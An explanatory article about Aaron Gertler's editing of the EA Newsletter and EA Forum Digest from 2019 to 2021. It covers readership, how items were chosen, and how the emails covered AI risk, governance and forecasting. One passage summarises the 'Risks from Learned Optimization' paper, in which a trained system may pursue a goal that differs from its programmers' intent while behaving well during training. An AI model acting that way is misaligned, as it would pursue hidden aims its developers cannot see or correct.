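# Aaron Gertler's editing of the EA Newsletter and EA Forum Digest, and their coverage of AI risk

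## Aaron Gertler's job and the two emails he produced

Aaron Gertler is a writer and editor who ran the EA Forum, the main public discussion site of the effective altruism movement, for about three years. During that time he also produced two emails for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the organisation behind the site. The monthly EA Newsletter contained articles, news and job openings for a broad readership of about 51,000 people in 2019. The EA Forum Digest, which Gertler started in autumn 2020, was a weekly list of recent Forum posts. Both emails covered the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) alongside poverty, disease and the treatment of animals.

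Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its members group the world's problems into cause areas, such as global health, animal welfare or AI risk, and debate which of them should get more money and people. CEA is a nonprofit that supports the movement as a whole. Its stated mission in *CEA update, Q4 2020* (2021) was to "build a community of students and professionals acting on EA principles". It runs conferences, helps local and university groups, publishes the newsletter and employs the people who look after the EA Forum. The Forum opened in 2014 and relaunched in 2018 with new software and a dedicated team, according to its wiki entry, *Effective Altruism Forum*. Readers vote posts up or down, and the votes help determine what appears on the front page.

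AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. AI governance is the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Forecasting means making explicit, checkable predictions, usually as probabilities, such as "a 30% chance by 2030". People in EA also forecast elections and epidemics, so forecasting only partly overlaps with the AI material.

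### How Gertler came to the job, and what it was

Gertler founded Yale's student EA group in 2014. By his own account, it began with about ten members and ended with about eight. According to CEA's staff page, *Aaron Gertler*, he studied cognitive science and wrote his thesis on how charities can improve their communication with donors. He then did technical support at a software company, freelance copywriting, a lot of tutoring, and some operations work for CEA and another nonprofit. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, turned him down in the last round of an application. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, later turned him down too, but its staff referred him to a CEA event for people interested in operations work. That led to a batch of about ten applications, including one for the CEA job.

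Gertler did not look at the EA Newsletter while he was job hunting, and he later counted this among his disadvantages. He had never used its job listings, which he later spent three years sending out.

Gertler's Forum profile lists him at CEA from 2019 to 2021, but late 2018 is a better starting date for the work. He wrote announcements for the Forum in November and December 2018, beginning with a welcome to the relaunched site.

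CEA gave him the title of Content Specialist, which covered a great many things. In July 2021 he made what he described as very rough estimates of where his time went:

- about 25% on things he sent out himself, namely the newsletter, the digest, write-ups for the EA Forum Prize (an award for good posts), his own Forum posts and the occasional social media post;
- about 25% on writing and editing for other people, including CEA's emails and progress reports and the drafts that Forum authors sent him;
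- about 20% on emails and outside meetings, including technical support for the Forum;
- about 15% on planning and internal meetings;
- about 15% on CEA's websites and the EA Handbook, a set of introductory readings.

In a forty-hour week, the first of these comes to ten hours, which the two emails shared with everything else in that category. Each email probably got no more than a few hours in an ordinary week. The estimate dates from near the end of his time at CEA, and the balance may have been different in 2019, when there was no digest.

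Gertler also had help with the newsletter. Max Dalton, who led CEA at the time, reported in *CEA's 2020 Annual Review* (2020) that CEA had put most of its online effort into the Forum that year and had passed more of the newsletter to a contractor. He added that readers' engagement held roughly steady although staff spent fewer hours on it. The Forum and all of CEA's online content together had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. The newsletter's issues carried no byline, so nobody can safely credit a particular summary from these years to Gertler himself, especially from 2020 on, given the contractor's part. It is clear enough that he was responsible for the newsletter as a whole, since CEA's staff page lists him as running both it and the Forum.

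### The newsletter before him

The newsletter began as a volunteer project. Evan Gaensbauer, an EA Forum user, announced an Effective Altruism Newsletter on the Forum in March 2015, and the Forum's wiki entry, *Effective Altruism Newsletter*, still links to his post. The oldest issue in CEA's archive, *The EA Newsletter*, dates from 12 October 2015, and CEA's staff have since dated the newsletter's start to that autumn. The team sent an issue every two weeks at first, then monthly from December 2015.

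Pascal Zimmer led that team. In the 7 December 2018 issue, CEA thanked him for helping to start the newsletter, leading it for three years as a volunteer, sending most of the editions and growing it to 50,000 subscribers. Other volunteers joined and left, and several also posted the early issues on the Forum as discussion threads.

The list passed 10,000 subscribers in summer 2016. The special EA Newsletter in which the team celebrated this is signed "Georgie, Michał, Pascal and Sören" but has no year. Its contents establish the year, because the results of the 2015 EA survey, GiveWell on the uncertain value of deworming, the launch of a new introductory website and an essay on switching between causes all match the issue that CEA's archive dates to 4 August 2016. On 7 August 2018, the EA Newsletter (2018) went to 48,663 people, and the January 2019 issue went to 50,914.

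The list grew almost fivefold in two years, then nearly stopped growing just as Gertler took over. A reader who reviewed CEA's published figures in a comment under *CEA: still doing CEA things* (2023) found almost no net gain in 2019 or 2020, modest growth in the next two years and a decline in early 2023, which left the list only about 15% larger than at the end of 2018. The commenter guessed, reasonably, that advertising had driven the earlier growth. On 21 May 2025 the newsletter had 58,715 subscribers, still only 15% more than in January 2019.

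The editing doesn't deserve much of the blame for the flat subscriber total, since CEA had chosen to spend its effort on the Forum, where pageviews rose by 90% in 2020 alone. The total also doesn't show turnover. By 2025 the list was losing some 200 to 300 subscribers with each issue and needed new ones to replace them. If turnover was similar in Gertler's years, a fair share of his readers at any time had only recently heard of effective altruism.

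In 2018 and 2019, the newsletter was a joint project of CEA and Rethink Charity, a nonprofit that housed several EA projects, including the research group Rethink Priorities. The Effective Altruism Hub, a website for the movement's local groups, had also helped. CEA is now the sole publisher.

The newsletter covered AI well before Gertler edited it. CEA's archive lists a few highlights for each issue, and in 2017 five of the twelve issues had at least one highlight on AI. These included an introduction to AI risk by Nate Soares, who directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research group; an assessment of that institute's research agenda by Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy; and advice on careers in AI policy from Carrick Flynn of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2018 two of the twelve issues did. January's highlights included a yearly review of the AI safety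 literature, and March's included a large report on the malicious use of AI, to which the Future of Humanity Institute had contributed.

Those counts are only a rough guide, because the highlights in the format Gertler inherited leave out most of each issue. None of the August 2018 highlights is about AI, but the full issue included a podcast on autonomous weapons, a recommendation for researcher Rohin Shah's email on AI safety and alignment, and news from EA organisations about grants for AI research. Subscribers who read only the highlights would have got a rather different idea of how much EA cared about AI than those who read the whole issue.

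### The digest and its readers

The digest was Gertler's own addition. He invited readers to subscribe in *Sign up for the Forum's new email digest*, posted on 14 September 2020. One of the first commenters asked for a choice between weekly, fortnightly and monthly editions. He settled on weekly, and five weeks after that post, *EA Organization Updates September 2020* (2020), one of his monthly round-ups of news from EA organisations, pointed readers to the Forum's "new weekly email digest".

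The numbering of later issues bears this out. *Posts we recommend from last week (Digest #125)* (Vaintrob, 2023) shares the list from an issue sent in the last full week of February 2023. If the digest never missed a week, the first issue went out in the first half of October 2020. If the first issue instead went out within days of the sign-up post, the editors missed about three weeks in two and a half years. Either way, the digest was weekly from the start and rarely skipped an issue.

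Vaintrob put the digest's readership at around 8,000 in February 2023. The newsletter then had roughly 57,000 subscribers, about seven times as many, judging by its 15% growth since 2018. The digest was probably smaller under Gertler, who had left fourteen months earlier. CEA's *EA Forum engagement doubled in the last year* (2021) gives a rough idea of his potential readership, reporting that the Forum had 727 monthly active users in October 2019, 1,140 a year later and 1,954 in October 2021. That autumn, the developers added a reminder on the site to subscribe to the digest.

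The two emails also had different kinds of readers. Digest subscribers had, almost by definition, already found the Forum and wanted more of it, while the newsletter's readers were more mixed. The best available evidence about the newsletter's readers is a survey that CEA has kept open to them since 2018. About 19% of respondents worked in academia or research, 17% were students and 14% worked in technology, and nearly half lived in Europe. The survey mostly asked for answers from people who had acted on something in the newsletter, so it surely overrepresents keen readers. It may also overrepresent students, who have easier actions to take than people in mid-career.

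The newsletter's effect on what readers did is harder to establish. For 2020, Dalton could identify six people who had signed up to give part of their income to charity as a direct result of the newsletter, and nine who had applied for an EA-related job or research position. These numbers are tiny compared with a mailing list of 50,000, but they leave out anyone who acted without telling CEA and anyone who read an article about AI and only changed their views.

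### The handover

CEA announced Gertler's departure in a paragraph on staffing in *CEA's headcount nearly doubled in 2021 and other updates* (2021). He confirmed it on 25 November 2021 in *Announcing my retirement*, and his last day was 10 December. He said he had enjoyed giving feedback to a few hundred people, organising question-and-answer sessions and "building up the Digest", among other things. He did not mention the newsletter, but he was writing to Forum users, who would have cared more about the Digest.

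By then he had already approached Lizka Vaintrob, who worked on CEA's events team, about succeeding him. She published his message in *About my job* (2023): "I think you'd be a strong candidate to take over as CEA's Content Specialist". He told her that a new person would be free to drop some of what he did. Vaintrob took the job in early 2022 and continued both emails. The newsletter editions she lists as her own in *Selected Forum posts* begin in March 2022, about three months after Gertler left.

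Toby Tremlett joined her in November 2023 and had taken over the newsletter by the following spring. Vaintrob wrote in *Announcing my departure from CEA* (October 2024) that she had left to become a research fellow at Forethought, where she would work on how to prepare for a possible period of explosive growth. Tremlett was still sending the monthly newsletter and weekly digest in mid-2025.

Gertler joined Open Philanthropy in January 2022 as its communications officer, to help its researchers publish more of their work. He stayed in communications there until 2025. According to his list of posts, he announced on the Forum on 18 November 2025 that Open Philanthropy had become Coefficient Giving. He now writes web content for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good. The newsletter had been recommending its articles and podcasts since before he became editor.

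## How items were chosen and summarised

The EA Newsletter (2019) of 4 April shows the layout that Gertler worked with in his first months. It begins with "Articles and Community Posts", six short items each linking to work on another site. One covers accidents in laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and another follows a writer to Kenya to see what happens after the charity GiveDirectly gives people cash. The rest are on nuclear war research, a vegan egg substitute in Brazil, a man who caught malaria on purpose to help test a vaccine, and a proposal from Geoffrey Irving of OpenAI for getting useful answers out of superintelligent AI. The editor, most likely Gertler, presumably chose all six, though the issue is unsigned and people at Rethink Charity, the co-publisher, may have had a say.

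"EA Forum Highlights" come next. CEA's archived copies of the March, April and June issues keep this heading but not the posts beneath it, so they don't show which Forum discussions of AI reached newsletter readers. The "Timeless Classic" follows, an older piece that the editor thought was still worth reading. In April this was a long podcast interview on farm animals, and in June it was Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning risks that could destroy humanity or ruin its long-term future.

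80,000 Hours did most of the choosing in the jobs section, because the editor mainly sent readers to its job board. The announcements in April were two surveys, a call for papers from an AI safety workshop in Macau, and an invitation to apply to Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to start charities. They read like notices written by the organisers, especially the last, which urges readers to apply early and uses an exclamation mark, so the editor probably only decided whether to run them.

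The issue ends with updates from thirteen organisations, which take up more space than everything above them.

### The organisational updates

Organisations, not the editor, chose what went into these updates. A note in the June issue describes them as "submitted by organizations and lightly edited for clarity", and the wording of the April entries shows that organisations were already writing their own. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an alignment research group at Berkeley, reported that three engineers had agreed to "join us", and Rethink Charity wrote about "our" research project.

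Gertler had some control over which organisations took part. He asked a list of organisations for news each month, and he warned in *EA Organization Updates* (2019) that he might turn down requests to join, depending on an organisation's "size, age, focus, track record, etc."

Because the organisations wrote the entries, some are much easier to follow than others. In March the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explained a blog post by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant in two sentences that a newcomer could follow. Kumar and Garrabrant had argued that the first generally intelligent systems might be safer if they contained no models of human beings, which goes against a common assumption in the field. In April CHAI gave only the title of a new paper, *Literal or Pedagogical Human? Analyzing Human Model Misspecifications in Objective Learning*.

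The count of AI items depends on whether it includes the organisation updates. In April, one of the six articles was about AI, but five of the thirteen organisations had some AI news. Most of the technical work was also in the updates, mainly those from CHAI and MIRI. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was absent from the March and April issues, and in June it invited researchers to get in touch but listed no papers.

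A count of items can also include the same event more than once. The EA Newsletter of 7 March 2019 covered the launch of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank on AI policy, in three places. It reported the $55 million grant behind CSET in the articles section, ran a special note on CSET's vacancies in the jobs section, and included an update from Open Philanthropy that mentioned the launch.

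On 7 August 2019 Gertler moved the updates to the EA Forum, in what he called an experiment. He gave three reasons: readers could search the updates more easily and comment on them, organisations could correct their entries after publication, and the newsletter would have more space. The newsletter often came close to the size beyond which CEA had trouble measuring how many people read an email. He left open the possibility of moving the updates back, but his list of Forum posts has a new round-up for nearly every month until November 2021.

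A co-director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research group, commented on the first post to add that the centre was hiring, including in AI safety.

After the updates moved to the Forum in August 2019, the newsletter would have contained less about AI even if the editor's taste in articles hadn't changed. A count that spans the move has to leave out the earlier updates or include the later Forum posts. The updates also lost most of their audience, because the Forum had far fewer regular users than the newsletter had subscribers, though some newsletter readers no doubt looked for them there.

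Even with the Forum posts included, the monthly numbers would be erratic. The first post has entries from fourteen organisations but no technical alignment papers. CHAI reported only that it had hired a director of strategic research and partnerships, and MIRI had no entry.

### Two summaries of AI work

In March and April 2019, most articles got one to three sentences. By the 12 June EA Newsletter (2019), the section had only five items, and the editor had started to explain the problem before introducing the article. The deworming item, for instance, spends two sentences on a 2004 study in Kenya and the later dispute over its findings before introducing the new paper.

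June's one AI article benefited less from the change. Readers learned that Helen Toner, CSET's director of strategy, had talked to the podcaster Julia Galef about her years of discussing AI with scientists and policymakers in the US and China, but they didn't learn any of Toner's conclusions.

The two AI summaries from March and April have more in them, and both can be checked against what OpenAI's researchers published.

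In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from about 8 million web pages. OpenAI reported that GPT-2 set records on seven of eight standard tests of how well a program predicts text, without training on the tests' own data. More surprisingly, it could also translate, answer questions and summarise articles to some extent without training for those tasks, though OpenAI said that its scores on them were far from the best. Its summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article.

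The March summary merges the two. It credits GPT-2 with "record scores on many writing tasks without specialized training", but the records were for predicting text, and GPT-2 scored poorly on summarising, which does involve writing. A newcomer would have wrongly concluded that GPT-2 had outscored every earlier system at a range of writing jobs. The general impression of a big advance in machine writing was fair, though, because GPT-2's sample passages were strikingly fluent for the time.

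The rest of the summary is accurate. OpenAI released a weaker version, held back the full one, and cited malicious uses. The writer didn't list those uses, which were fake news, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse. A more serious omission is the argument over the decision. Within days, many machine learning researchers had objected, some because outsiders couldn't check the work and some because they thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger for publicity. There was room to mention this, since an item two places earlier in the same issue mentioned the debate over a chart of falling poverty that Bill Gates had shared.

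**Debate.** April's item linked to a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. Irving was there to discuss an idea that he, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had set out in a 2018 paper, *AI safety via debate*. It works roughly like this:

1. A person asks a question that is too hard for them to answer.
2. Two AI systems each propose an answer, then take turns making short statements for their own side and against the other.
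3. The person decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner, so each system gets better at exposing the other's mistakes.

Irving and his colleagues were trying to solve a problem with simpler methods, in which people just rate an AI system's answers. Those methods fail once people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. In a debate, an opponent with every reason to find the flaw helps the judge, who may only need to settle one small disputed point at the end. This approach depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

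They supported the idea with an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge with limited time who checks an answer alone can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. If the judge instead watches a debate between perfect players, the range expands to PSPACE, which contains all of NP and covers any problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Their main experiment was much simpler. A program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels. How well human judges would do was an open question, and they discussed the risk that people would be biased or easily fooled.

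The April summary briefly and accurately describes the set-up, in which several AI agents argue over a question in front of a human judge. It then gives Irving's reasoning that "we might know a good answer when we see it", even when we can't produce one. This is a fair first step in the argument, but it is the case for having people rate answers, and debate is for questions where that isn't enough. A careful newcomer would immediately ask how we could recognise a good answer if the task is too complicated for us to understand. The summary leaves out the reply, which is that the other debater would point out what was wrong with a bad answer.

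The tone is suitably modest, since Irving only "suggests" the idea. The reader would have understood what debate is but been misled about why anyone expects it to work. I think this is a worse fault than the GPT-2 slip if the aim was to explain alignment research, but a smaller one if the aim was to get people to listen to the podcast.

### What Gertler said about his standards

In July 2021 Gertler wrote that the job had made him moderately better at what he called "EA-style" writing, by which he meant avoiding hyperbole, checking facts more often and representing different points of view fairly. He was describing his own progress across everything he wrote, not setting out an editorial policy for the newsletter.

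The spring 2019 issues suggest that he had room to improve, or at least that he was short of time. April's item about the malaria volunteer repeats March's word for word. The jobs section in both months included the claim that 80,000 Hours had added more than 100 positions "this month alone". That was true in March, but in its own update further down the April email, 80,000 Hours put the number at just over 50. These are the kind of small errors that happen when an editor builds each issue from the previous one.

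Gertler doesn't seem to have published any rules for choosing items. His posts about the job, the updates and other newsletters contain none, though he may have explained his approach in a comment somewhere. His answers in *AMA* (2021), a question-and-answer session that CEA's staff held on the Forum that May, contain none either, and nobody there asked him how he picked articles. He did say that people easily took his personal views for CEA's or the whole community's, which is a risk with an unsigned newsletter.

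Gertler discussed selection publicly for other projects. He asked in one post what he should put in the EA Handbook, and in another how CEA should run the Forum Prize.

A few hints survive. The editor explained the special note on CSET's vacancies in March 2019 by saying that new organisations rarely launch with so many open jobs. That October, for readers of the newsletter who wanted more of the same, Gertler compiled a *List of EA-related email newsletters* (2019). He looked for similar content and a perspective "at least adjacent to common EA perspectives", which is a loose test. Under AI he listed three:

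- the Alignment Newsletter, which summarised and criticised new alignment research;
- ChinAI, in which Jeff Ding of the Future of Humanity Institute translated Chinese writing on AI;
- Import AI, in which Jack Clark of OpenAI covered both technical progress and policy.

Subscribers who wanted more than three sentences on a paper therefore had somewhere to go.

Gertler's successors have described the work as a matter of judgement. Vaintrob wrote in *About my job* that she read and skimmed material on the Forum and elsewhere to decide what to feature, sometimes asked other people about her choices, and got feedback on her newsletter drafts. Tremlett (2025) wrote in *Writing about my job* that the work depends on "good taste", particularly the ability to distinguish content that adds information from content that repackages it. Gertler probably worked similarly, since they took over the same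 two emails from him, but neither successor was describing his practice.

### How the digest was compiled

There is even less evidence on Gertler's digest, and no issue from his time appears to be publicly available. The best account of the method is in *Forum Digest* (2022), where Vaintrob answered some common questions roughly four months after he left. She linked to some recent issues, but that August a reader was still asking for a permanent archive.

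Vaintrob said that the digest contained some of the team's favourite posts from the past week, usually with a few questions or requests. The team did not simply pick the posts with the most karma, the Forum's score based on readers' votes. It might, for example, choose a question with too few answers over one that had already had plenty of attention. She thought its choices probably had above-average karma, but only because the team tended to agree with the voters. With around 20 new posts a day, the team had to leave out good ones.

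One Digest issue from early 2023, reposted as *Highlights from last week*, lists about 25 posts, or roughly one in six of that week's posts if people were still posting at the 2022 rate. Ten are recommendations, headed by a post that scored experts' 2016 forecasts of AI progress, and the others come under community, opportunities and news. Most entries consist of a title, an author and a reading time, so readers had to rely almost entirely on the title to tell what a post was about, whereas the newsletter's editor had to explain articles to strangers. It is unknown whether Gertler's issues looked like this.

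On 11 May 2023 a Forum user, Will Aldred, commented that the digest seemed to rank the newest posts highest. It normally went out on a Wednesday, and he thought a post from Tuesday tended to appear above one from the previous Thursday. If he was right, the digest wasn't simply ranking the week's best posts, and authors had an odd incentive to publish on Tuesdays. Aldred said he might have misread the pattern, and he gave no figures. The archived thread has no reply from the editors. His complaint concerns Vaintrob's digest, seventeen months after Gertler left, so it shouldn't be taken as evidence of how the digest was ordered in 2020 or 2021.

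## What readers were told about AI from 2019 to 2021

From January to July 2019, the newsletter under Gertler ran 41 items in its articles section. Seven were about AI and one was about forecasting.

| Issue (2019) | Articles | On AI | On forecasting | The AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | 4 | 1 | 0 | The case for taking AI seriously as a threat |
| 11 February | 6 | 1 | 0 | Careers in US AI policy |
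| 7 March | 8 | 2 | 0 | $55 million grant to CSET; GPT-2 |
| 4 April | 6 | 1 | 0 | Geoffrey Irving on debate |
| 9 May | 6 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 12 June | 5 | 1 | 0 | Interview with Helen Toner |
| 11 July | 6 | 1 | 1 | Interview with Jaan Tallinn |
| **Total** | **41** | **7** | **1** | |

Each item counts as one article, even if the editor added a second link on the same subject. An item counts as an AI article only if AI is its main topic. The repeated malaria item counts twice. The count leaves out jobs, announcements, organisational updates and Timeless Classics. It also leaves out the Forum highlights, which CEA's archived copies omit.

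The articles are the best part of the newsletter to count, because the editor chose them and readers probably clicked on them most. In the March 2025 issue, articles, podcasts and similar links received 69% of clicks, and jobs received 23% (Tremlett, 2025, *State of the EA Newsletter*), though readers in 2019 may have behaved differently. Adding the Timeless Classics would keep AI's share at about 17%, since one of the seven was about AI.

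Sixteen of the 41 articles were about global health and poverty, more than twice as many as were about AI. Six were about animals, and six were about other dangers to humanity and its future, such as nuclear war, biological weapons and asteroids. Besides the one on forecasting, the other five were on general matters such as how to choose a charity. Someone else might group an article or two differently, but AI would still be well behind poverty and about level with animals.

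The tally stops in July 2019 because no later issue from Gertler's time seems to be online. The Centre for Effective Altruism's archive page has headings for 2019, 2020 and 2021 but lists no issues under them. The seven issues above, which are on separate pages, are about a fifth of those he was responsible for. They also predate the pandemic and GPT-3, the much larger language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, so the balance may well have changed before he left.

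The December 2018 EA Newsletter, the issue before these seven, announced that Gertler had taken over. It had a similar balance, with one AI item among seven. The AI item linked to MIRI's new research directions and mentioned that MIRI had decided to share less of its work.

### What the AI articles were about

Three of the seven AI articles were about governance. In February the EA Newsletter (2019) linked to what it called the most in-depth article 80,000 Hours had published, which made the case for working on AI policy in the US and described careers to aim for. In March it reported that Open Philanthropy's largest grant to date had gone to CSET, a new think tank, and that Jason Matheny, a former director of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, would lead it. June's article was the interview with Toner, who worked at CSET.

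Two of the seven articles concerned a single think tank, whose main funder also supported the newsletter's publisher. Open Philanthropy's update in the May EA Newsletter (2019) did disclose a $2.8 million grant to CEA, but a reader would have had to connect that line, near the bottom of the email, with an article from two months earlier. The newsletter would probably have covered CSET anyway, since a $55 million grant was big news for the movement.

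The only introduction to AI risk among the articles came in January. The EA Newsletter (2019) told readers that Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox's Future Perfect section, "explains why we should take AI seriously as a threat to humanity", and that her colleague Dylan Matthews, a sceptic, had changed his mind after reading the article. This may have persuaded people to click, but the editor gave none of Piper's reasons, so anyone who read only the email didn't learn from it why she considered AI a threat.

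That winter and spring, the newsletter relied mainly on Piper's writing to cover catastrophes in general. It also linked to her summary of a Nick Bostrom paper about technologies that could destroy civilisation, and to her articles on laboratory accidents and on natural threats such as supervolcanoes.

Newcomers got a better introduction in May, when AI was absent from the articles but filled the Timeless Classic. The editor explained that AI risk was a major concern for many people and organisations in EA, and offered two ways into it:

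- Tim Urban's "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", a book-length illustrated essay for people with no background, which the newsletter had already featured in June 2017;
- Open Philanthropy's more formal case for why a donor might work on the problem.

The editor told anyone who read Urban to also read Luke Muehlhauser's clarifications and corrections. This was good practice, and the only time in these seven issues that the editor pointed readers to criticism of a piece about AI risk.

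June's Timeless Classic, Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk, was also relevant, though the editor didn't mention AI. The item opens with the argument that humanity can't handle such risks by trial and error, because nobody would get a chance to learn from a disaster of that size. People who worry about advanced AI often make the same argument, saying that researchers have to solve the problem beforehand because the first serious failure of a very capable system might be irreversible.

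The July 2019 EA Newsletter featured Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major early funder of alignment research. The summary said that he had explained his concerns about "nonhuman minds" on Future Perfect's podcast and had talked about how popular culture portrays AI. The word "alignment" appeared in the articles section only this once in seven months, and the editor didn't define it.

April's article on debate was the only one that described a technical idea for making AI systems safe. The GPT-2 item was also technical, but it wasn't about safety research.

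From April onwards, every AI article was a podcast interview. A good interviewer asks the questions a newcomer would ask, but an hour of audio is long for someone with a mild interest in the subject, so more of these readers presumably relied on the summary alone.

The summaries of the governance and people items gave readers little information. Tremlett said the newsletter now aims to run more items of the form "X says AGI might come soon and this is important because Y". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) In 2019 the editor usually named X but left out Y. Readers learned that Piper, Toner and Tallinn had commented on AI, but had to click to find out what they had said. The debate item was the main exception.

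The newsletter also reported more doubt about poverty programs than about AI risk. Readers learned that microcredit had failed to live up to its promise, that economists had argued over deworming, and that neither cash nor jobs had left a group of Ethiopian jobseekers better off after five years. None of the AI articles reported a disagreement or a disappointing result. This is surely partly because there were no field trials of AI risk to report. But plenty of machine learning researchers thought the concern was overblown, and the only skeptic featured in the newsletter was Matthews, who had just changed his mind.

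### AI in the organisational updates

In the organisational updates in January, the Future of Humanity Institute announced two large reports together: Allan Dafoe's research agenda for AI governance and Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*. The update gave only the titles, so it did not mention Drexler's argument that very advanced AI might arrive as a collection of specialised services rather than as a single agent with its own goals. That argument challenged how many people in the field pictured advanced AI.

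In the February issue, the institute also reported on a survey of the American public's views on AI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk said in the same issue that it had co-organised a safety workshop with more than 20 papers.

In July's updates, MIRI announced the most important technical item of the seven months, a paper that is now a standard reference in alignment research. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* describes a problem that can arise when programmers train a system to score well on some objective. The training may produce an optimiser, meaning a system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. That goal can differ from the one the programmers had in mind, even if the system behaves well during training. MIRI wrote in its one-sentence update that these optimisers "emerge in the course of learning", which is accurate but would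 have meant little to a newcomer.

In the same email, Tallinn's interview had a full paragraph near the top, and the learned optimisation paper had a sentence near the end. This was probably the right choice for general readers, because the paper is long and hard. But a good three-sentence summary was possible, and the editor had written something similar about debate in April.

The updates also contained a rare case for spending money on something other than AI. In December 2018, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people if ordinary farming fails, reported that alternative foods compared favourably with AI alignment in its new cost-effectiveness models. The alliance was assessing its own work, so readers had reason to be cautious.

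### Forecasting

The two main forecasting items both appeared in July 2019 and involved Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied predictions for more than 30 years. He identified "superforecasters", people who are unusually good at making predictions. The lead article that month was his second interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The newsletter had featured his first in December 2017.

The summary opened with the claim that forecasting is "critical to everything we do". Readers were then told that most people are bad at it and that Tetlock had advice on how to improve, but the summary included none of that advice.

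The second item was an announcement that Tetlock was recruiting for a prediction tournament. Participants would predict how changes to a game of *Civilization V*, a strategy computer game, would affect the rest of the game, and explain their reasoning. A simulated world is useful for this because researchers can change one thing, run the game again and see what happens, which they can't do with real history. People who did well during practice might go on to join teams with superforecasters and be paid $1,000 for 20 to 40 hours of work. Readers had four days to sign up.

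Neither item mentioned AI. A subscriber in 2019 would have seen forecasting presented as a general skill for preventing wars and economic disasters, and would not have learned from these items that people in EA also used it to estimate when advanced AI might arrive. One of the updates included a more practical tool, a web app for calibration training that Open Philanthropy announced in January. Calibration training teaches people to be right about 70% of the time when they say they are 70% sure.

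### What Gertler shared on the Forum

Forum posts under Gertler's name fill some of the gap after July 2019. His list of posts includes more than 200 from 2019 to 2021, most of them routine, such as monthly threads and prize announcements. Judging by the titles, seven were specifically about AI, six from 2020 and one from 2021.

The six from 2020 all shared other people's work:

- **February:** research by AI Impacts on past technologies, which looked for sudden jumps in progress as evidence on whether AI might also advance abruptly.
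- **April:** *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a spoof paper that "proves" machines can never be larger than people, to mock weak arguments that they can never be more intelligent.
- **July:** *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI X-risk fails*, on the sensible rules of thumb that lead people to dismiss AI as a threat to human survival before they have heard the argument.
- **September:** Open Philanthropy's report on how much computing power it would take to match the human brain.
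- **December:** *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, about how people might live alongside artificial minds that have moral claims of their own.
- **December:** Open Philanthropy's account of its grants for AI governance.

These are more demanding than the newsletter's AI articles. In the brain report, Joseph Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations per second was more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, which nobody then had. Forecasters use estimates like this to predict when AI could rival people. In June, Gertler had also linked to *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an Open Philanthropy study of economic growth over thousands of years, which bears on whether growth could suddenly speed up again.

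The newsletter had mostly covered policy and people, while about half of these posts were about the pace of technology. Neither had much on alignment research. Judging by their votes, Forum users don't seem to have been very enthusiastic about the AI posts. The post on governance grants scored highest, at 63, and the digital minds paper scored 12. For comparison, a podcast with Sam Harris and the philosopher Will MacAskill that Gertler shared in 2021 scored 173.

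Gertler posted 31 announcements of EA Forum Prize winners, covering November 2018 to July 2021. The prize rewarded posts and comments that showed what the Centre for Effective Altruism called "the kind of content we most want to see". A small panel of judges picked the winners, so the results reflected more than Gertler's taste.

In October 2019, one of the three winning posts was about AI. Richard Ngo won second place and $500 for *Technical AGI safety research outside AI*, about questions in the field that need expertise from other disciplines. Gregory Lewis won first place and $750 for a post on how often real-world data are too limited to settle a question. Nuno Sempere came third with a post on how to divide credit between people who achieve something together. We can't tell from one month how often AI posts won, but the result shows that the judges were willing to reward fairly specialised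 work on AI safety, which the newsletter barely covered.

Some readers had complained that the 2018 edition of the EA Handbook, an introduction to EA, leaned too heavily towards AI and the long-term future. Gertler asked Forum users what to put in the third edition and, in May 2020, for their feedback on it. This was a sensible way to avoid the same complaint, although it didn't guarantee that readers would like the new balance.

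### His own views on AI risk

In April 2020, Gertler posted "Book Review: The Precipice", a link to a review on Slate Star Codex, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, according to *Essential facts and figures*, a list of that month's Forum posts. In the book, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at about one in ten. Gertler evidently thought the review was worth reading, but sharing it doesn't show whether he accepted Ord's figure.

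The closest he came to giving his own view was a question he asked the Forum on 14 June 2021, after two and a half years of sending out AI news: "What is an example of recent, tangible progress in AI safety research?" He seems to have been collecting concrete examples of all kinds, probably to help explain EA to other people. Eight days later he asked for examples of successful social change, and in August he asked for the EA movement's most notable accomplishments. The question about AI safety therefore probably doesn't show that he doubted the field's progress.

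## How far the selection tracked the community's priorities

In the first seven months of 2019, 17% of the newsletter's articles were about AI. Whether that was a lot depends on AI's share under other editors and on how much coverage people in EA thought it deserved.

### Before and after Gertler

The Centre for Effective Altruism's archive page lists AI among the highlights of four of the twelve issues in 2016, five in 2017 and two in 2018. For 2023 and 2024, the page gives only subject lines, and six of the twelve mention AI in each year. None of the three subject lines from early 2025 mentions it. The entries for 2022 and for Gertler's years are empty.

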